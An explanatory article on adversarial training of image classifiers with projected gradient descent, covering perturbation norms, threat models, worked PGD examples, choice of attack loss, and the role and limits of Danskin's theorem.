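# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent, and its reading as data augmentation

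## Adversarial examples, perturbation limits and how robustness is counted

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to give the right answer on inputs that someone has altered to make it fail. The standard form for image classifiers comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). It uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a search that alters each training image in many small steps, within a fixed limit, to raise the classifier's error as much as it can. The classifier then trains on the altered image with the original label. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), likens the method to data augmentation, the common practice of training on modified copies of images. When *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set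 up a public leaderboard of defences, the best entries were variants of PGD adversarial training.

### Images, weights and two gradients

A classifier takes an image as a vector of numbers, x. For a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, x has 784 values, each between 0 and 1. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, so x has 3,072 values. The classifier turns x into one score per class, and a last step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. The scores also depend on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, which are written together as θ. A network often has many millions of weights.

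Training needs a measure of error, and for classification this is usually the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ, x, y) = −log p(y | x, θ)

Here y is the correct label and p is the probability the network assigns to it. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 on the correct class gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

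The loss L depends on both the weights and the pixels, so it has a gradient with respect to each, and backpropagation computes both. Each entry of the weight gradient, ∇θL, is the rate at which the loss changes when one weight changes slightly. The pixel gradient, ∇xL, has a corresponding entry for each pixel value. Training holds the images fixed and moves the weights against ∇θL to lower the loss. Adversarial training alternates this step with an attacker's step, which holds the weights fixed and moves the pixels along ∇xL to raise the loss.

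### Ordinary training and ordinary augmentation

Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over the N labelled images in the training set:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

This is called empirical risk minimisation. "Risk" is the expected loss on images drawn from the same source as the training set, and the average loss over the training images is used as an estimate of it. In practice, the training program computes ∇θL on a small random batch of images, adjusts the weights slightly and moves on to the next batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

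A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly and still do worse on new ones. Data augmentation is a common remedy. Each time an image comes up, the program may mirror it left to right, or crop it at a random position so that the object shifts by a few pixels. The label stays the same, because a mirrored truck is still a truck. In the formula, the average loss over random versions of xᵢ replaces the loss on xᵢ. Mądry, Makelov and their co-authors combined such crops and flips with adversarial perturbations on colour images.

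Two features of ordinary augmentation matter when comparing it with adversarial training. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that its transformations imitate variation the designer expects in real images. They also come from the same distribution throughout training, regardless of the network's errors.

Four data sets recur in this research:

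- MNIST holds handwritten digits as 28-by-28 greyscale images.
- CIFAR-10 holds 32-by-32 colour images of animals and vehicles in ten classes.
- CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes and is much harder.
- ImageNet, in its usual version, holds larger photographs in a thousand classes.

Most of the networks belong to three families. A ResNet (residual network) adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. A WideResNet keeps that design but gives each layer more channels. WideResNet-28-10, for example, has 28 layers and ten times the basic width. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes each patch's representation from all the others. WideResNets dominate the CIFAR-10 results. With ordinary training, a WideResNet-28-10 correctly classifies 96.0% of CIFAR-10 test images and 80.75% of CIFAR-100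 test images, according to the reference figures Bunzel (2026) collected in *VanillaBench*.

### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" for an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. For each image, they picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would produce it while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Finding the smallest change is hard, so they approximated it with a general-purpose optimisation algorithm. The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. In their best-known illustration, AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, labels assorted altered photographs "ostrich".

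A comparison with random noise on MNIST shows that the networks were vulnerable to adversarial changes specifically, rather than to just any disturbance. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

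Changes made to fool one network also fooled others. When Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for one small network and fed them to another, smaller one, the second network misclassified 20.3% of them. Random noise of somewhat larger size caused it no errors. Some examples also worked on networks trained on separate images, so they cannot be an accident of one training run. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits Battista Biggio and colleagues with independently finding a similar attack the same year, and notes that researchers had evaded simpler classifiers in spam filters by 2004.

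Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because deep networks behave too much like linear models. Early guesses had instead blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so an attacker can shift every pixel slightly in whichever direction its weight makes harmful, and hundreds or thousands of these small shifts add up to a large change in the score. As evidence that deep networks share this weakness, Goodfellow and colleagues offered the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single step along the pixel gradient and would work poorly if the loss curved sharply. It made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits.

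The explanation is certainly right for linear classifiers, but it is disputed for deep ones. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks that are exactly linear within small regions and found that the path to an adversarial image crosses many such regions, whereas the explanation assumes that the network is close to linear. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Security Matters*, object that some attacks succeed by changing only one or a few pixels, so they can't depend on many small changes adding up. A later hypothesis, which NIST mentions as a possible explanation, is that networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns in the data that do not match human perception.

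The MIT lecture notes point out that empirical risk minimisation minimises the average loss on unmodified images. The formula includes no adversary, so there was little reason to expect the trained model to resist one.

### Norms and the epsilon ball

To train or test against small changes, one has to fix what "small" means. Write the perturbation as δ, a vector with one entry for each pixel value, so that the altered image is x + δ. The usual measures of its size are the L-p norms:

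‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. As p goes to infinity, the largest entry dominates, so the L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one value. For a three-pixel perturbation δ = (3, −4, 0), the L1 norm is 7, the L2 norm is 5 and the L∞ norm is 4.

The epsilon ball around x is the set of all images x + δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. For a two-pixel image, it is a square under L∞, a disc under L2 and a diamond under L1.

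The most common limit on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is L∞ with ε = 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. So ε = 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. A value of 3 can only range from 0 to 11, because values cannot be negative. All 3,072 values in an image can change at once, each either up or down. Some papers keep the original scale and write the same limit as ε = 8.

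On ImageNet the usual L∞ limit is 4/255. On MNIST it is 0.3, or about 76/255, and the digits stay legible under changes this large because they are almost pure black and white. The MNIST limit could not go much higher, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any digit into a uniform grey square, as Mądry and colleagues observed of an earlier experiment.

The usual L2 limit on CIFAR-10 is ε = 0.5. An attacker can spread this evenly over the 3,072 values, changing each by only about 2.3 levels, or change a single value by 127. Changing every value by the full 8 levels that the L∞ limit allows gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, so the L∞ limit leaves room for much larger changes overall. Li and colleagues note that the L∞ limit is also convenient because it means the same thing at any image resolution, whereas an L2 distance grows with the number of pixels. L1 limits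 are rarer, and Croce and colleagues listed L1 only as a candidate for a future leaderboard.

Researchers choose these limits so that the true label should stay the same everywhere inside the ball. A small rotation also preserves the label, but the rotated input can lie far outside the ball. Croce and colleagues therefore call robustness to small L-p changes necessary but not sufficient.

### What the attacker knows

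A threat model defines what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows. Most of this research defines the allowed changes by a norm and a maximum size ε.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and weights, and can therefore compute the pixel gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the model's outputs. Some black-box attacks use the probabilities that the model returns, while in harsher settings the attacker sees only the predicted label. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute network, computes the perturbation on it, and submits the perturbed image to the target model.

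Perturbations computed on the target network itself are much more effective than those computed on another network. Mądry and colleagues tested a seven-step PGD attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when the perturbations were computed on the network itself, to 64.2% when they came from an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when they came from a copy trained only on unaltered images. The last attack alone would have made the network look almost immune. Few real attackers know as much about a network as the white-box case assumes, but defence research concentrates on that case because it comes closest to the worst possible attack.

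### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and ε.

Suppose a model classifies nine out of ten test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. An attacker then searches the epsilon ball around each of the nine and finds a misclassified version of four. The attack fails on the other five, so robust accuracy is five out of ten, or 50%. The image the model originally got wrong counts as a failure under both measures because a perturbation of zero is always allowed, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

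Suppose a second attacker searches harder and breaks one of the five survivors. Robust accuracy drops to 40%, though the model has not changed. Robust accuracy should count only images for which no perturbation in the ball causes a misclassification, but computing that exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Any attack can miss such a perturbation, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Comparisons therefore use a common test called AutoAttack. It runs a fixed set of four attacks and counts an image only if it survives all four.

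On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255, an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. The 2017 PGD method, with a WideResNet-34-10, stands at 87.14% and 44.04%. The top entry, from 2024, reaches 93.68% and 73.71%. Bunzel averaged both measures over all 186 defended models that the leaderboard listed in its four L-p settings:

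| Setting | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, ε = 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, ε = 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, ε = 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, L∞, ε = 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

Robust accuracies from different rows are not comparable. The L2 figure for CIFAR-10 is higher than the L∞ figure largely because, as Bunzel notes, an L2 limit of 0.5 is the weaker threat. The ImageNet models are tested at half the ε of the CIFAR models, but on a task with a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10.

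## How projected gradient descent builds the perturbed image

A white-box attacker looks for the perturbation inside the epsilon ball that raises the loss most:

maximise over δ, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε: L(θ, x + δ, y)

Mądry and colleagues call this the inner maximisation, because adversarial training places it inside an outer minimisation over the weights. The loss of a deep network rises and falls irregularly as the pixels change, so no practical method is sure to find its highest point in the ball. PGD looks for a high point by repeating a simple move:

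1. Start from x plus a random perturbation drawn from the ball.
2. Compute the pixel gradient ∇xL at the current image.
3. Move a distance α in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
4. If the image has left the ball, project it back, which means moving it to the nearest point of the ball.
5. Clip any pixel value that has gone below 0 or above the maximum.
6. Return to item 2, until a fixed number of steps is complete.

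For the L∞ norm, one pass through the loop is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇xL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, and Π stands for projection and clipping together.

### The direction of a step

Over a short enough step v, the loss is nearly linear. Writing g for the pixel gradient,

L(θ, x + v, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢvᵢ

The best step maximizes the sum Σᵢ gᵢvᵢ without exceeding the length α. This step depends on the norm used to measure length, as Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) explain in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*.

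Under L∞, each vᵢ can lie anywhere between −α and α, regardless of the other entries. The term gᵢvᵢ is largest when vᵢ is α for a positive gᵢ and −α for a negative one, so v = α · sign(g). A pixel with a small gradient moves as far as a pixel with a large one, because the limit applies to each pixel separately.

Under L2, the step must satisfy ‖v‖₂ ≤ α, so a larger change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum Σ gᵢvᵢ cannot exceed ‖g‖₂‖v‖₂, and it reaches that value only when v points the same way as g. The best step is therefore v = α · g/‖g‖₂. With a gradient of (0.3, −0.4, 0) and α = 1, the L∞ step is (1, −1, 0) and the L2 step is (0.6, −0.8, 0).

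Both formulas ignore the gradient's length. This helps because the gradient at an unaltered image is typically so small that steps proportional to it make little progress, as Maini and colleagues note.

Under L1, the absolute changes must add up to at most α, so the best step puts the whole change on the single entry with the largest |gᵢ|, which gives (0, −1, 0) in the same example. On a CIFAR-10 image, each step would then change one value out of 3,072. The loop can also stall, because once that value reaches the end of the pixel range, the next step may push it against the same limit. Maini and colleagues restrict each step to values that can still move and spread it over a random number of entries between 5 and 20.

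Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, gave a better reason for spreading the step across pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, no value can change by more than 1, so an L1 budget of 12, a common choice on CIFAR-10, cannot all go to one value. For images with random pixel values, they calculated that the steepest change using the whole budget alters more than 24 values on average. They also said that PGD for L1 had no standard form, unlike PGD for L∞ and L2.

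### Projection and clipping

Projection returns the nearest point of the ball in straight-line distance. For the two common norms it has a simple formula:

- L∞: replace each δᵢ with min(ε, max(−ε, δᵢ))
- L2: replace δ with δ · ε / max(ε, ‖δ‖₂)

The L∞ formula clips each entry separately to the range [−ε, ε]. The L2 formula scales all entries by the same factor so that the perturbation has length ε, or leaves it unchanged if it is already inside the ball. With ε = 2.5, the perturbation (3, −4, 0) becomes (2.5, −2.5, 0) under L∞ and (1.5, −2, 0) under L2.

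The image must also stay within the range of valid pixel values. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, put both limits into one formula on the 0-to-255 scale, where x′ᵢ is the value after the step:

x′ᵢ → min(255, xᵢ + ε, max(0, xᵢ − ε, x′ᵢ))

Under L∞, projecting onto the ball and then clipping to the valid pixel range gives the nearest image that satisfies both limits, because each limit is an interval for each pixel. Under L2 and L1, the same two steps give an image that satisfies both limits, but not always the nearest one. Croce and Hein showed that under L1 this shortcut prevents the attack from reaching some permitted images and makes it weaker. They derived the exact projection, which takes about as long to compute. The difference matters most for L1 because its usual ε is much larger.

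### The name

PGD raises a loss, although "descent" normally means lowering one. The name follows the habit of stating optimisation problems as minimisation. Mądry and colleagues describe the method as projected gradient descent on the negative loss. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) say in a footnote in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that they are doing gradient ascent but keep the acronym. Cevher (2024) calls the name incorrect in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data*.

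The textbook projected gradient method moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient, whereas the L∞ version of PGD uses only the gradient's sign. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) treats PGD as the textbook method with a separate step size for each pixel, set by that pixel's gradient. Kurakin and colleagues had published the L∞ loop before the 2017 paper as the "basic iterative method", which starts from the original image instead of a random point.

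### Three pixels worked through

Take an image of three pixels with the values (128, 2, 250), in units of 1/255. A linear model with two classes computes one logit, which is a score before its conversion into a probability:

z = −0.05x₁ + 0.02x₂ − 0.04x₃ + 16.86

The model predicts the positive class when z is above zero. The original image has a positive label and z = 0.50, so the prediction is correct. The probability of the positive class is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is 0.62 here, and the cross-entropy loss is −log p.

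The pixel gradient of this loss is −(1 − p) times the weights (−0.05, 0.02, −0.04). Its signs are (+, −, +) for every image because 1 − p is always positive. With ε = 8 and a step size of 2, each step adds 2 to the first and third pixels and subtracts 2 from the second. The random start is (+3, −5, +1).

| | Before projection and clipping | After | Logit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | (128, 2, 250) | 0.50 | 0.47 |
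| Random start | (131, −3, 251) | (131, 0, 251) | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Step 1 | (133, −2, 253) | (133, 0, 253) | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Step 2 | (135, −2, 255) | (135, 0, 255) | −0.09 | 0.74 |
| Step 3 | (137, −2, 257) | (136, 0, 255) | −0.14 | 0.77 |

The model misclassifies the image from step 2 onwards. At step 3, the epsilon ball stops the first pixel at 128 + 8 = 136. The pixel range stops the second and third pixels at 0 and 255, well inside the ball. A fourth step would leave the image unchanged.

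FGSM is the one-step case. It starts from the original image and moves the full length ε:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇xL(θ, x, y))

In the example, FGSM gives (136, −6, 258), which clipping turns into (136, 0, 255), the same image that PGD found. FGSM does as well as PGD here because the gradient signs never change. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, the kind of model used in this example.

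### When the loss is curved

In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Suppose that two mid-grey pixels change by δ₁ and δ₂, and that the loss changes by

0.10δ₁ − 0.03δ₂ + 0.02δ₁δ₂

At the original image the gradient is (0.10, −0.03), so FGSM with ε = 8 moves to (8, −8), where the loss is 0.24 lower than on the original. The gradient is accurate at the starting point, but over a distance of 8 the product term outweighs the increase the gradient predicts.

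PGD with a step size of 2, also starting from the original, moves first to (2, −2). The gradient there is (0.06, 0.01). Its second entry has changed sign, so the next step increases the second pixel instead of decreasing it. The perturbation then passes through (4, 0), (6, 2), (8, 4) and (8, 6) to reach (8, 8), where the loss is 1.84 higher than on the original, the largest increase in the ball. PGD relies on the same linear approximation as FGSM, but only over short distances, and it computes a new gradient at each step.

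Real networks show the same effect. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues measured an accuracy of 32.7% under FGSM and 3.5% under PGD. They also found that for small ε, the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to reach nearly the same point as PGD. *SORA* (2026) measures the curvature by comparing the gradient directions at the first two PGD steps. If the directions nearly agree, one step would have worked about as well. If they are close to perpendicular, the first gradient gives little information about where the high losses lie.

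### Steps, step size and restarts

These are typical settings for training, with ε and the step size on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Data and norm | ε | Step size | Steps | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | Mądry and colleagues |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | Mądry and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50 | Maini and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, L1 | 12 | 1.0 | 50 | Maini and colleagues |

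The number of steps times the step size limits how far a pixel can travel. A pixel must travel 2ε to cross the L∞ ball. For their 100-step test attacks, Mądry and colleagues set the step size to 2.5ε/100, so that a run could reach the edge from any starting point and still move along it. Ten steps of 2/255, another common setting, also give 2.5ε when ε is 8/255. The original seven steps cover only 14/255, so a pixel that starts at one edge of the ball cannot reach the other.

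More steps help up to a point. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 1,000 steps with a range of step sizes against four adversarially trained networks. The loss levelled off after a few steps unless the step size was extremely small, and such small steps did not reach a higher loss in the end. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength. In a wider comparison on 43 models, ε/4 was most often the best of three fixed step sizes. For ε = 8/255, this is the usual 2/255.

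A fixed step size can also make PGD cycle between the same points. If the loss peaks when a pixel has changed by 3, and the pixel moves from 0 in steps of 2, it will go to 2, then 4, then back to 2, and never reach the peak. Auto-PGD, a later variant by Croce and Hein, halves the step size when progress stalls. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) uses this cycling to end runs early without weakening the attack.

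The random start matters because the ball can contain several local maxima, points where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby. In the two-pixel example, a run that starts at (−6, −7) goes to the corner (−8, −8) and stays there. The loss there is only 0.72 above the original, compared with 1.84 in the best corner. The usual remedy is to restart PGD from several random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

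Restarts can matter even for a linear classifier if it has more than two classes. Gowal and colleagues describe a one-pixel image that a linear model misclassifies at one end of the allowed range but not at the other. The attacker's loss rises towards both ends, so PGD from a random start reaches the correctly classified end half the time, and two starts succeed with a probability of 75%. They then generated a million random three-class linear classifiers. When a misclassified input existed, PGD with two starts found one 96.16% of the time.

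With limited computation, using more restarts means taking fewer steps in each. Gowal and colleagues suggest tuning the other settings with a single start, then spending the remaining computation on restarts. On the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, going from 40 steps to 100 lowered the measured accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%. Using 20 restarts of 40 steps lowered it to 90.4%, but took eight times as much computation as the 100-step run. Mądry and colleagues used no restarts during training because each image gets a new random start in every epoch. For testing, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses a conventional setting of 20 steps and three restarts, and its loss curves level off before the last step.

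### Which loss to raise

An attacker wants a misclassification, but the count of errors jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful gradient. PGD therefore needs a smooth substitute. The default is the cross-entropy loss, which in terms of the logits zᵢ is

−z_y + log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

PGD can fail when a model is very confident. In the three-pixel example, the gradient contains the factor 1 − p, which approaches 0 as p approaches 1. Eventually the computer rounds it to exactly 0. The sign of the gradient is then also 0, and PGD stops changing the image. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value and PGD was ineffective. Dividing all the logits by a constant restored the gradients without changing the model's predictions, and the measured robust accuracy was then much lower.

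The common alternative is the margin loss, or Carlini–Wagner loss:

−z_y + max over i ≠ y of zᵢ

The margin loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, so it is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the image. It comes from a list of seven candidate losses in Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Because it skips the softmax, its gradient does not shrink when the model is highly confident. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) recommends losses of this kind because logits change roughly linearly with the image, while the cross-entropy can change exponentially.

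Gowal and colleagues found that cross-entropy and the margin loss worked about equally well on most models, with the margin loss slightly better on some. Croce and Hein found a bigger difference. Averaged over their 43 models, the best fixed-step PGD left a robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss.

A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong class t. It can lower the cross-entropy for the label t, which reverses the sign of each step, or raise the logit difference z_t − z_y. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability to get more interesting mistakes on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. An attacker who wants any error can try a different target at each restart. In the linear models of Gowal and colleagues, using one restart for every wrong class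 always finds a misclassified input if one exists.

### The loss surface and the first-order adversary

PGD could stop at a poor local maximum and miss perturbed images with much higher loss. Earlier researchers had considered the inner maximisation intractable and settled for one-step approximations. To see how much local maxima matter in practice, Mądry and colleagues took five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and started PGD from 100,000 random points in the L∞ ball around each image, running it until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks.

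The runs ended at many different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to each other. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss was lower in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. For each image, the losses at the maxima clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers among the 100,000 runs. These losses were much lower for the adversarially trained networks. It seems to make little difference which maximum PGD finds, so a single run is usually good enough for training.

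Some of the perturbations even pointed against the gradient at the original image, a direction that FGSM would never take.

From these results, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order adversary, meaning an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the image, will find significantly better maxima than PGD does. A network robust to PGD would then be robust to all first-order attacks. They compared this with cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computation can break it. Since nearly all large-scale optimisation in machine learning uses first-order methods, they considered this class of attacks broad enough to cover those of the time.

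The experiment cannot rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss, as the paper acknowledges. The L∞ ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners, a number with 925 digits, and 100,000 starts sample almost none of them. All the runs also used PGD, so their agreement shows that the method gives consistent results, but every run would miss a maximum that is hard to reach with PGD.

The clustering also depends on how the network was trained. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, repeated the restarts on MNIST networks whose training kept the logits small or similar to one another. On some images, PGD reached a high loss only from certain starting points. One of these networks had a robust accuracy of 70.6% under the default 40-step attack. More and larger steps reduced that to 39.0%, and 10,000 restarts reduced it to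 5.0%. For a network with PGD adversarial training, the same attacks gave 95.2%, 92.7% and 88.0%. The conjecture holds much better for that network, though the default attack still missed a fair number of adversarial examples.

Later first-order attacks support a narrow version of the conjecture. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD lowered the average robust accuracy over the 43 models to 54.00%, less than a point below the best fixed-step PGD. Switching to the margin loss made a difference of more than four points. PGD thus seems to maximize a given loss nearly as well as any gradient-based attack can, but a high cross-entropy is only a proxy for misclassification.

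PGD can miss adversarial examples, as Mądry and colleagues found with their own MNIST network, which they had trained against L∞ perturbations. When they used PGD to search for L2 perturbations, it found hardly any adversarial examples even at ε = 4.5, which is large enough that the changes could alter the true digit. The network was far more vulnerable to an attack that used only its predictions and no gradients. They suggest that the network had probably learned to threshold its input pixels. Thresholding makes the output flat almost everywhere, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

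## Training on the perturbed images

Adversarial training changes the weights so that even the most harmful perturbation does little damage. Mądry and colleagues wrote this goal as a single formula:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ, with ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε: L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

The term in brackets is the highest loss anywhere in the ε-ball around image i. When ε = 0, the formula reduces to empirical risk minimisation.

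If the highest cross-entropy loss in the ball is below log 2, or about 0.69, no perturbation in the ball causes a misclassification, whatever method an attacker uses. A model that misclassifies an image gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that image is at least log 2. A low loss under PGD does not prove that no such perturbation exists, because PGD may not find the highest loss.

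Mądry and colleagues trace the idea of preparing for the worst case to the statistician Abraham Wald, who from 1939 studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk, and to robust optimisation, the field that grew from such problems. They credit three papers from 2015, led by Ruitong Huang, Uri Shaham and Chunchuan Lyu, with first stating the min-max problem for adversarial examples. All three relied mainly on one-step attacks much like FGSM, and Mądry and colleagues replaced these with PGD in their 2017 paper.

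### One minibatch

For each small batch of images, or minibatch, the training program does the following:

1. Draw the images and their labels, and apply the ordinary crops and flips.
2. Add a random perturbation from the epsilon ball to each image.
3. Run PGD on each image for a fixed number of steps, without changing the weights.
4. Keep the resulting images as plain pixel values, and discard the record of how PGD computed them.
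5. Compute the average loss on these images with their original labels, and its weight gradient ∇θL.
6. Move the weights a small step against that gradient.
7. Discard the perturbed images and draw the next batch.

The perturbations stay fixed while the weights change. This is a simplification, because the most harmful perturbation depends on the weights, and a full derivative would account for that dependence by differentiating through every PGD step. Item 4 leaves the dependence out of the derivative. Items 5 and 6 are then the same as in ordinary training, except that they use the perturbed images. When an image comes up again in the next epoch, PGD computes a new perturbation for it using the new weights.

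### Danskin's theorem

An example with one weight and one pixel shows why holding the perturbation fixed can give the right update. Let the loss be

2θδ − δ², with δ between −1 and 1

For a weight θ between −1 and 1, the attacker's best choice is δ = θ, which gives a worst-case loss of θ². At θ = 0.5, the slope of θ² is 1. With δ held at 0.5, the loss is θ − 0.25, and its slope is also 1. The two slopes agree because the loss is flat in δ at its maximum, so a tiny shift in δ barely changes the loss. If θ moves to 0.4, the true worst-case loss is 0.16, and the loss with δ still at 0.5 is 0.15.

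Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, covers the general case. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss in the ball around one image, and suppose that the loss has a continuous gradient in θ. When the weights move in a direction h, φ changes at the rate

φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in Δ*: h · ∇θL(θ, x + δ, y)

Here Δ* is the set of perturbations that maximize the loss. If it contains only one, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to ∇θL at that perturbation. The loop above would then be plain gradient descent on the worst-case loss.

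Real networks do not meet these conditions. Most use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so the loss has kinks where no gradient exists. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks take up no volume, so training should never land exactly on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem that allows for kinks but still requires a perturbation that reaches the highest loss. If the perturbation reaches only a local maximum, the gradient with respect to the weights can be zero, and training stalls even though the worst-case loss could still fall.

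PGD usually finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues argue that the theorem can still be applied to a smaller region in which PGD's result is the maximum. The update then lowers the loss at that adversarial example, but the argument does not cover the rest of the ball. Maini and colleagues accept that the theorem does not strictly apply and point to the good results in practice. In the 2017 experiments, the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training.

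### When several perturbations tie

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion in a corollary, which states that stepping against a nonzero gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that this is false when several perturbations tie for the highest loss.

Cevher's seminar slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a small counterexample. Let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of 0. If the attacker returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the update pushes θ below zero, which raises the worst-case loss however small the step. The published proof shows that the loss rises when the weights move along the gradient, and concludes that it falls when they move the other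 way. This doesn't follow, because at a kink like the one in |θ| the loss can rise in both directions.

No update could have helped in that example, since θ = 0 is already the best weight. With two weights, the loop can increase the worst-case loss even when a better update exists. Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, and their weight gradients are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A step of 0.1 against the first gradient changes the weights by (−0.2, −0.1). To a first approximation, the loss falls by 0.5 at the first perturbation but rises by 0.1 at the second, so the worst-case loss rises. Changing the weights by (0, −0.1) would have lowered both losses by 0.1.

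Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), a method that looks for such a shared direction. It collects several adversarial examples for the same image, computes the weight gradient at each, and steps against the best weighted average of those gradients. In the example, one third of the first gradient plus two thirds of the second gives (0, 1), which leads to the better update. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts DDi to text classifiers, explains that the few examples approximate a set of maximisers that could be infinite.

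Exact ties should be rare in a real network, but near ties can cause the same problem, because a single update may raise the second perturbation's loss above the first's. Near ties seem common, since Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima with similar losses in an experiment with 100,000 starts, and Cevher's slides report the same pattern.

On CIFAR-10, DDi, which corrects the error in the corollary, increased robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. However, PGD still did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a very common design, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

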